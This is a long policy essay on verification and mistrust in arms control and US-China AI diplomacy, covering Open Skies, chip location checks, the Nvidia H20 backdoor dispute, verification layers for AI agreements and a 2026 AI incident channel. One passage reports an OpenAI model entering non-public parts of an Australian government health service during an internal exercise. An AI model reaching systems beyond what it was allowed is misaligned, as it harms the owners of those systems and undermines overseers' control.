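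The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles included a way to check compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States had proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused. American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections at a single missile factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. Mikhail Gorbachev also had other reasons to want better relations, so the sensor doesn't fully explain the agreement.

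The model also assumes that someone punishes a cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This is a serious objection. If the penalty for getting caught were 1 in the example instead of 6, deterring a cheat would take a *t* of 0.8, which is too high even for two states that suspect nothing.

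### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange details of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. He explained the idea to Nikita Khrushchev at the buffet that evening. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955), the reaction was "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said the flights would merely confirm the fragments of information that both intelligence services already had.

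Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov that during the war he would surely have given a great many roubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both countries against surprise attack. Both sides thought the photographs would be useful, but they disagreed about the purpose they would serve.

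Khrushchev said privately that he was convinced Eisenhower was sincere. But he publicly called Eisenhower's Open Skies plan an "espionage plot", according to *Eisenhower Presents His "Open Skies" Plan*, and Time reported that *Pravda* had denounced it as "spying". Eisenhower hardly contested the description, writing to the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, in 1956 that "surely that kind of intelligence is desirable and necessary".

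The Soviet leaders had good reason to refuse, whatever they thought of Eisenhower's motives. War on the Rocks' *When the World's at Stake* points out that their security depended on hiding how weak they were, so the flights would have given the United States a great deal of valuable intelligence. Refusing would give it a propaganda victory instead. Eisenhower reportedly said later that he had known they would never accept.

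The United States was already developing the U-2 spy plane when Eisenhower made the Open Skies offer. *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* gives the Soviet rejection as a reason for continuing the project. U-2s began crossing Soviet territory in July 1956. A Soviet official who called Open Skies an intelligence operation was describing it accurately. The U-2 program doesn't prove that the offer was a trick, though, because a president who feared a surprise attack would want the photographs with or without permission.

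Soviet leaders objected to some kinds of inspection but not others. A chronology hosted by ICAAD records that they turned down an American offer in October 1955 to include US bases overseas. Papers Past's *Russia Calls for New Arms Talks* reports that in November 1956 they proposed a smaller version themselves, with aerial photography up to 500 miles on either side of the East–West border in Europe. That zone would have covered West Germany and much of France but only the western edge of the Soviet Union. In 1959 they accepted on-site inspections in Antarctica, where they had little to hide. They seem to have been protecting particular secrets, as Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, and politer American language would probably not have changed their answer.

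### What a refusal proves

In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that American officials sometimes proposed inspections they would not have considered safe for the United States, confident that Moscow would refuse and leave Washington the "moral high ground". In 1984 officials disagreed about whether to do this in the chemical weapons talks. The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted "unimpeded" access to every military or government-owned facility. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs and the intelligence agencies replied that the United States should not "table proposals it cannot itself accept".

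The American government also refused inspections when its own secrets were at stake. In 1991 it opposed stronger monitoring of the ban on biological weapons, mainly to protect its biodefence programme, although it had recently discovered an enormous illegal Soviet programme. Both governments refused inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. An official applies a double standard when he treats a rival's refusal as an admission of guilt but considers his own government's refusal prudent.

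That mistake contributed to the Iraq War. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to the office because it hid the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam's life. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

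Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Some American intelligence analysts suggested at the time that such fears explained Iraq's obstruction, but senior officials took it as evidence of hidden weapons. Their suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had deceived inspectors for years, but they neglected how their own government's plotting might look to officials in Baghdad.

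### When the proposal comes from a rival

Reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because a rival made it, can reduce support for even a plan that would leak no secrets. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described an early test, a 1986 street survey of Americans about a proposal to halve both superpowers' long-range nuclear weapons at once and then reduce them over about 15 years until hardly any remained. The proposal was Gorbachev's, but the researchers told some people that it came from President Reagan and others that it came from a group of strategy analysts. Ross (1995) reports in *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* that 90% of those who thought the proposal was Reagan's considered it even-handed or favourable to the United States, compared with 80% of those who thought it was the analysts' and 44% of those who thought it was Gorbachev's.

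*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports the same effect in a live conflict. Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when they believed it was Palestinian. In a second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, also thought that a plan attributed to their own dovish government was relatively bad for Israelis and good for Palestinians. So people may also distrust their own government's proposals if it belongs to an opposing political camp. A third study examined whether people interpret a plan's terms differently depending on its author, which is easy to do when the terms are vague.

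Suspicion of a rival's proposal is often reasonable. A rival presumably proposes what suits it, so someone who can't judge the details may sensibly take the source as a clue. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of superpower arms control, argues that the Reagan and first Bush administrations used the language of "strategic stability" for proposals that shifted the nuclear balance in America's favour. The proposals limited Soviet advantages in numbers but not American advantages in high technology. A Soviet analyst would have had reason to trust them less because they came from the United States.

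### Nvidia's chips and the suspected backdoor

Location verification for AI chips has met a similar reception. American officials wanted it because smugglers were getting around the export restrictions of October 2022. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because even light could not travel farther and back in that time. Using several servers can narrow the location to a country or region, but the method reveals nothing about what the chip is computing.

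In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification on export-controlled AI chips within six months of becoming law. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster was planning a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification. The same month, Nvidia said the government would let it resume selling the H20 to China, a chip it had made less powerful to comply with American export limits.

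On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20 chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote control. A few days later its security chief, David Reber, rebuked both Washington and Beijing, saying that Nvidia's chips had no "kill switches" and should never have them.

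The lawmakers' proposals were poor evidence against the H20, since a bill to require a feature suggests, if anything, that existing chips lack it. But the broader suspicion had some basis. The Snowden documents had shown that the NSA intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and implanted surveillance tools in it. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, though not in the chips themselves, when they thought the shipments might end up in China.

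China's regulator may also have had commercial motives. Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and officials discouraged purchases of the H20 that August. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. The Chip Security Act was still before Congress at the end of 2025.

### Would either side accept its own demand?

If a Chinese company made most of the world's AI chips, and China's legislature wanted the chips in American data centres to report their location to a trusted server, the American government would almost certainly refuse. It has already restricted Huawei's telecoms equipment and, in January 2025, Chinese software and hardware for connected cars, largely because of what Beijing could make the suppliers do. American officials regard that reasoning as ordinary caution. The Chinese regulator applied the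 same reasoning to Nvidia, though it went further by suggesting that the risk already existed in a particular product.

Beijing would do no better on the test. When it tightened export licensing for rare earths in 2025, it too required foreign buyers to declare how they would use them, but it would be very unlikely to let American officials track Huawei's AI chips in Chinese military laboratories.

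Location verification also differs from arms control because China never agreed to keep American chips out. The check enforces an American rule on a Chinese buyer and gives China no matching view of America's own chips, so to China it is surveillance by a supplier, even though an American official may call it verification. A reciprocal version, in which both governments declared and located their largest clusters of AI chips, would be a fairer test of what each would accept.

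### Designs for checking an AI agreement

AI is hard to inspect because outsiders struggle to tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and because it is deeply embedded in the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that these two features of a technology matter most. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

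Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out the most detailed scheme so far. They deal only with work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, such as training the largest models, so that smaller users keep their privacy. Inspectors would have to establish two things: that a country's declared computing was what it claimed to be, and that it had no undeclared computing elsewhere. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of doing this, which they call layers:

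| Layer | What it inspects | What could leak | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what the chips ran | Models, data and code, if protections fail | Chip designers and manufacturers |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The same, in transit | Whoever builds and vets the taps |
| Power meters and other sensors | Physical signs of computing, plus samples of the work | Scale and timing; code and data sent for checking | Whoever secures the sensors and the checking computers |
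| Whistleblowers | What staff know | Unrelated secrets that staff also know | Staff, and whoever receives their reports |
| Interviews | What staff tell inspectors | The same | Interviewers, and staff not to lie |
| National intelligence | Whatever an agency can obtain | Anything | The agency making the accusation |

With the sensor layer, inspectors could check a developer's work without receiving its model. The developer declares what its chips did and keeps records of the training run. Inspectors choose parts of the run to repeat on a small cluster of computers that both governments have secured. If the results match the records, the declaration was probably honest. Power meters help inspectors find undeclared computing. If the power used implies 100 units of computing and the declared work accounts for only 70, the developer has to explain the other 30. Like the missile sensor of 1987,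 a good version would reveal little beyond whether the developer kept the rules.

Engineers have not yet built much of this. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, think cheats could probably get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers still need tests that detect faked code and data, tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. The chip layer poses an extra difficulty for China, because American companies design most of the best AI chips and a Taiwanese company makes them. Taps and sensors seem more promising politically, since both countries could examine them and attach them to chips already in use.

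The layers that depend on people need the least preparation and look the most like spying. A Chinese engineer who secretly reports a violation to an international body is a whistleblower under the scheme, but Chinese prosecutors might well call the engineer a foreign agent. National intelligence, the sixth layer, includes hacking. If Chinese hackers broke into an American data centre to check that OpenAI was keeping an agreement, the break-in would be malicious under the definition in the 2012 American directive.

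Arms control negotiators have overcome this problem before. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, chiefly spy satellites. This made a form of espionage a legitimate way to check compliance. Hacking would be much harder to legitimise, because an intruder in a data centre could copy or sabotage the model, whereas a satellite can only observe.

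Some strategists want AI projects to be open to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) analyses a scenario in which governments hold back each other's AI development by threatening sabotage. The scenario stays stable only if they can see each other's projects well enough to attack them. Barnett and Scher consider this scenario dangerous and prefer an internationally verified halt. But as long as it has supporters, an official asked to reveal the location of a country's largest data centres has a reason to ask whether the information would also be used to plan sabotage.

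Baker and colleagues warn about similar abuses. They want several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses verification equipment, so that no single government could shut down another's chips. This would address part of the Chinese complaint about the H20, but only if China is one of those parties.

### What rivals could work on together

Rival governments would find a device easier to trust if both had helped design it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider which research rivals could safely share. Joint work might make AI generally more capable, help the rival more than one's own side, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared infrastructure. Tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons are risky to share because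 they involve sensitive security information. Bucknall and colleagues judge verification methods and shared protocols most suitable for cooperation.

Some precedents are encouraging. In the Joint Verification Experiment, American and Soviet scientists worked together on methods for verifying nuclear limits. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing the weapons' secrets. The later Open Skies Treaty, which succeeded where Eisenhower's plan had failed, let the country being observed inspect the foreign aircraft before takeoff or insist on supplying its own. American and Chinese AI researchers also know each other. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American papers on AI safety.

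Verification tools could also contain backdoors, so each side's engineers would still need to check a joint design by attacking it. They could do that on a test cluster that holds no valuable models. Building the same system into working data centres would be much more sensitive.

### The military exemptions

Even excellent verification tools would be of little use if a government could keep them out of any building it called military. Two of the main legal texts on AI already contain military exemptions. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, excludes national defence. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security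 interests, as long as those activities respect international law, including human rights law.

These exemptions are not double standards in themselves, because they apply equally to every party and don't condemn anyone else's military AI. Neither text was meant to reassure a military rival. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member governments, which would probably have blocked a law that covered their armies.

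The exemptions cover the systems that worry rivals most. If a company sells a system to both hospitals and an army, European regulators can examine the civilian product, but not a separate version built only for the army. A foreign government therefore can't learn from the regulators whether that version translates documents or selects targets. Governments also largely decide for themselves what counts as national security.

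An agreement between the United States and China would fail if it copied this approach, since either country could move forbidden training into an exempt data centre. It could instead limit what inspectors learn at military sites. Power meters, for example, might show how much computing a site did without revealing what the computing was for. Military planners would still have to disclose the site's existence and size, which they might refuse to do.

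### What fairer language could change

Fairer language would help most where officials misread each other. They could stop treating a refusal as proof of cheating and ask which secrets the inspection would expose. They could also describe proposals more precisely, since "backdoor" can mean a location check, a remote off switch or a way to copy data, which carry very different risks. Having neutral experts present a plan might help too, since Americans liked Gorbachev's proposal much better when they thought analysts had written it.

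The National Institute for Public Policy would call much of this naive. It ridicules the idea that "opponents with hostile designs" would limit capabilities they consider critical. Some opponents may indeed refuse, but *Negotiating Primacy* describes American governments protecting their own critical capabilities in much the same way. If this behaviour proves hostile designs, then both sides have them. Otherwise, negotiators can look for limits that leave each side's most valued capabilities alone, as many successful agreements have.

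Changing the vocabulary can't solve the problem of a chip whose inner workings the buyer can't check, or of data-centre machines that hold both a company's civilian models and an army's targeting software. It also can't undo what governments have done. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying, but Iraq had reason to doubt that the United States would leave such a body alone. Keeping spies out of inspection teams would reassure a rival more than any change of wording.

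Political change can also create openings for agreement that better language or sensors would not. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Gorbachev's reassessment of his generals' secrets seems to fit this argument. If a similar opening comes for AI, negotiators will only be able to agree to install sensors that already exist, so the technical work will have to be well advanced by then.

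## What the records of AI talks show

After a diplomatic meeting, each government usually publishes a readout, its own summary of what the two sides said. Readouts are selective because officials write them for voters, allies and superiors as well as for the other side. Comparing the two is more useful than reading either alone, since the governments probably agreed on any point that appears in both. A point that appears in only one is usually a complaint, a wish or something the other side preferred not to discuss.

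### Geneva, May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold them when they met in California six months earlier. Afterwards, each government reported its own complaint and did not mention the other's. The White House said the Americans had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (China). China's Foreign Ministry said its delegation had taken a stern position on American restrictions and pressure against Chinese AI, which mainly meant the limits on chip exports.

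Neither government criticized its own conduct. The White House named only China as a misuser of AI, though the word "including" implies that there are others. China's Foreign Ministry presented the country as a supporter of AI for good and of a leading role for the United Nations, and the only wrongdoing it described was American. Both governments also omitted their own military AI, though the delegations may have discussed it, since a readout contains only what a government wants to publish.

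The two complaints aren't directly comparable, because Washington objected to how China uses AI, while Beijing's complaint was about American limits on technology sales. American officials had told reporters beforehand that these controls were not up for negotiation, so the Chinese delegation was presumably complaining for the record. Still, both governments called the exchange constructive, and the talks went ahead even though Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors the same day. The two governments held no second round before he left office.

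### The pledge on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi got further when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI, without saying what that would involve.

The Lima pledge came at an unpromising time. In July, China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. In September, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul, and China declined. The Seoul blueprint also called for human control, but over every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could include the software that detects incoming missiles. The Lima pledge covers only the decision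 itself. China may have had other objections to the Seoul text, but the narrower wording did not restrict either country's early-warning systems.

The pledge was easy to make for other reasons. Hardly any leader wants to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, and the Pentagon had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. The pledge required no inspections, so neither side had to reveal how its command system works. It also applied to both countries in the same words, without accusing either of planning anything different.

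The pledge is weak evidence of either country's intentions, because an aggressor would lose nothing by agreeing to it. Outsiders also cannot verify it, because a command system that leaves the final order to a person may look the same from abroad as one that does not. The pledge could still do some good if officers in either country can later use it to argue against automation.

### New York, September 2026

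Trump and Xi revived the subject in May 2026, when they agreed at their Beijing summit to hold new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may well persuade sceptics in Congress, but a Chinese security official who read it could reasonably conclude that the talks were an intelligence operation, much as Khrushchev saw Open Skies as espionage.

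By the time the two sides met, American agencies had accused QTFY of hacking for the Chinese state and had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still open to discussing "shared risks", according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). His phrase was milder than the one the White House used after Geneva because it described the dangers as common to both countries.

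Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the American proposal, under which each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" and presented the idea as a line of communication rather than a treaty.

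Li called the talks "not bad". Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, but Stanciuc reports that the Chinese readout did not address the American proposal. Beijing seems to have wanted credit for holding the talks before it had decided what to accept.

Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the talks. This kept China's complaint from Geneva off the agenda, while the Americans reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, which is close to their own complaint there in 2024. A practical defence of this unequal treatment is that a warning system can work whether or not China can buy the best chips, and that linking the two issues might have made both fail. But a Chinese official could fairly reply that Washington had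 decided which subjects counted as safety.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce called the New York meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The Foreign Ministry, which had led the Chinese side in Geneva, seems to be no longer in charge of the talks. When a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, on 8 October when the next session would take place, she told the reporter to ask "the competent authorities", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026).

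Trade negotiators meet often and have deadlines, so they are well placed to get an agreement signed. But they can also use anything under negotiation as leverage. If the tariff truce collapses, either government could suspend AI warnings along with soybean purchases, even though a runaway AI agent would be just as dangerous as before.

### One agreement in two vocabularies

On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two texts, which are nearly identical apart from a few words:

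| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | "Established" | Agreed to establish |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text did not use the new term. Trump dislikes the word "artificial", and the change probably doesn't affect what the agreement covers. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person. Read that way, the American text would cover few or no existing systems, while the Chinese text could cover a faulty chatbot. This difference could make the channel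 harder to use, because both sides will have to agree quickly on what has gone wrong.

The agreement was one item among many at the summit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces and to extend their trade truce by two months. It says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but quotes Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

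### What an alert would have to contain

Neither the US nor China has said who would staff the channel, what counts as an incident or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

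American companies' models have already entered outside systems by accident, so the danger is real. In June 2026, according to the same EconoTimes article, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia is an ally and could be expected to accept that the entry was an accident. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials there would have had to decide whether to believe an American who said it was a mistake.

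A warning helps only if the people who receive it think one is more likely after an accident than after a deliberate attack. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a telephone network and put the probability of an accident at 0.3. They think Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents and as cover for 20% of deliberate operations. A warning should then raise their estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.63. If they think Washington would be equally likely to send a warning in either case, their estimate should stay at 0.3.

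So an incident channel needs some trust, although much less than inspections do. Washington could make its warnings more credible by sending them before the other side notices anything, or by including records of what the agent did. Spies would be reluctant to do either, because it would end their access.

Some Chinese officials seem to want a more demanding arrangement than the one Bessent described. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators who hoped to use the November session to define "major risk" and "serious loss of control", and to settle which incidents governments must report, how fast, and with what information. The post adds that the mechanism should not remain a verbal promise and should set consequences for a side that fails to report.

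Anonymous briefings to a state-linked account carry little commitment, and Beijing may not accept such rules for its own companies. But the briefings fit badly with the American view, which Drexel expressed, that Chinese intransigence is holding up agreement on AI. On this subject, the American side ruled out anything resembling a treaty.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the two countries had begun a dialogue on superintelligence and were establishing a direct channel for prompt warnings, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The tense suggests that the channel was not yet working. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that he wanted the dialogue to cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under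 human oversight. By late November, no date had been announced for the dialogue.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio was less encouraging on the same day. Asked whether there had been serious discussions since the last summit, he said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but "we don't have anything to announce on it", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

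Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The Chinese readout attributes no view on AI to Trump and mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

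BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a much better result, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and the claim needs better support. China's readout mentions no such agreement, and Chinese officials would have had every reason to publicise one, since Xi had just asked for it.

On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published an article in which Abiri, the critic of "Regulation Sacrifice", suggested that the two governments next discuss developers' duties before they release a system. In the caption, the next session was still due that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session or published a readout of one since. Officials may have met quietly, but as of early December the September agreement had no known results beyond the technical conversations that Rubio mentioned.

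### Did accusations get in the way?

The channel counts against the view that blame prevents cooperation. The two governments announced it a month after the QTFY accusation and 18 days after the accusation about copying models. The accusations continued in October, and relations were no calmer before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American chip restrictions and the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

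Earlier disputes had mixed effects on talks:

| American act | What Beijing did |
|---|---|
| Charged five Chinese officers with hacking (May 2014) | Suspended a joint working group on cyber issues |
| House Speaker visited Taiwan (August 2022) | Cancelled several sets of military talks |
| Shot down a Chinese balloon (February 2023) | Declined a call from the US defence secretary |
| Accused Volt Typhoon of hacking infrastructure (May 2023) | Denied it; received the US secretary of state the next month |
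| Sold arms to Taiwan (July 2024) | Suspended nuclear arms control talks |
| Made the QTFY and model-copying accusations (August–September 2026) | Denied them; agreed to the AI channel |

Beijing usually broke off contact over Taiwan or the use of force. The exception was in 2014, when it suspended a working group on hacking because Washington had accused its officers of hacking. That accusation blocked cooperation at least for a while, though the presidents reached a new agreement on hacking 16 months later, under the threat of sanctions. The 2014 charges named individual officers, whereas the Justice Department's action in August 2026 was against internet domains. This list covers only prominent cases, so it can't show how often accusations damage cooperation.

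The balloon case also suggests that the new channel might be of limited use. The two defence ministries already had a telephone link in 2023, but it did not help once one side had decided not to answer.

Other motives could easily explain why hacking accusations did not stop the agreement in 2026. The trade truce was due to expire on 10 November, and both governments wanted more time. According to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), American officials thought that China was behind on its purchases of farm goods other than soybeans, and that its deliveries of rare earths were falling short. Trump wanted more of both. An analyst told Ng that the Republican losses in the midterm elections gave Trump a further reason to secure something for farmers. Xi was about to host the Asia-Pacific summit and could show that he was keeping Washington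 engaged.

Fear may also lead governments both to accuse each other and to make agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, because they had come close to war. If American officials believe that AI-directed hacking is getting worse, they will both accuse China more and want a hotline with it. The August accusations and the September proposal would then have a common cause, and their sequence would be little evidence of whether blame does harm.

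A better claim is that blame makes agreements narrower. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for cooperation on shared vulnerabilities but considered mistrust an obstacle. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought the US and Chinese governments might start by sharing non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could hinder even that.

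The Trump administration has also avoided AI commitments with countries it does not accuse of anything. In February 2025, it refused to sign a vague declaration at an AI summit in Paris that China did sign. Trump's opposition to global regulation would probably have limited any agreement with China even if the two governments had spoken politely of each other. In 2024, even while the Biden administration was accusing China of misusing AI and keeping hidden access to American infrastructure, each government co-sponsored the other's United Nations resolution on AI, though both resolutions left out military uses.

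### Beijing's reply to Britain

China's Foreign Ministry argued the opposite on 4 November 2026, saying that accusations do harm cooperation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, had reportedly said that China was "highly likely" to use AI frequently for hacking by 2028. It also called China the "most sophisticated and sustained" cyber challenge facing Britain.

Mao Ning answered that Britain was using familiar accusations of cyberattacks to suppress Chinese AI. According to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026), she said doing so would not help mutual trust and would damage Britain's credibility in cooperation on AI safety. She called AI-related hacking a common challenge and wanted new rules for it under the United Nations.

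Mao had a point about evidence, because the British statement was partly a forecast of attacks that had not happened. One could make the same forecast about Britain, since GCHQ helps to run the National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive operations and will very likely be using AI by 2028. A defensive agency has no duty to warn the public about its own colleagues, but readers of the warning would learn about only one side of the competition. Mao's reply was no more balanced. She said the warning was meant to hold China back and did not say whether Chinese hackers use AI, though Anthropic had reported a year earlier that a Chinese state group did.

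She did not name any meeting, project or exchange that China would cancel, and China does not seem to have cancelled any in response. China had attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in 2023 and signed its declaration, even though Britain had already accused it of hacking many times. The damage to British "credibility" therefore looks more like a consequence that Beijing would like criticism to have than one it has imposed.

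Mao's ministry had not made that threat as clearly to Washington, though Washington had published far more detailed accusations that same autumn. Beijing wanted tariff relief and chips from the United States and had less to lose by criticizing Britain. If that explains the difference, how much an accusation hurts cooperation depends partly on what else the accuser can offer.

### What experts agree on

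Experts who do not have to defend a government are sometimes more candid. In a track two dialogue, specialists and former officials meet without formally representing their countries. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one on AI and national security since 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the early rounds and published paired essays in the magazine *Noema* in December 2020. Their title, *Together, the U.S. and China Can Reduce the Risks From AI*, implies that the risks come from both countries, an admission found in few official texts of the time.

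The Brookings–Tsinghua group has also worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. Definitions matter because they can settle who is guilty before anyone looks at the facts, as Obama's definition of "malicious cyber activity" did. Weapons that choose their own targets are the best example. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them by five features, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started and that it learns to go beyond what people expect of it. Under that definition a drone with an off switch is not an autonomous weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up anything it was likely to build.

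The Pentagon's policy is worded more loosely, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Appropriate" leaves a lot to the commander, and American diplomats long resisted the stricter phrase "meaningful human control". Two officials could thus agree that people should stay in charge of weapons while one meant an off switch and the other meant a general's approval. A glossary that put the two meanings side by side would at least reveal the disagreement. It would also make it harder for either government to use a definition it does not apply to itself when accusing the other of abandoning human control.

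The negotiators reportedly want to define "major risk" first, which suggests that this kind of work is of some use to officials. Yuyuan Tantian also spoke to track two participants and California state senator Jerry McNerney, and found the prospects for cooperation better than a few months before. McNerney thought that his state could build trust with China first if the federal government moved slowly.

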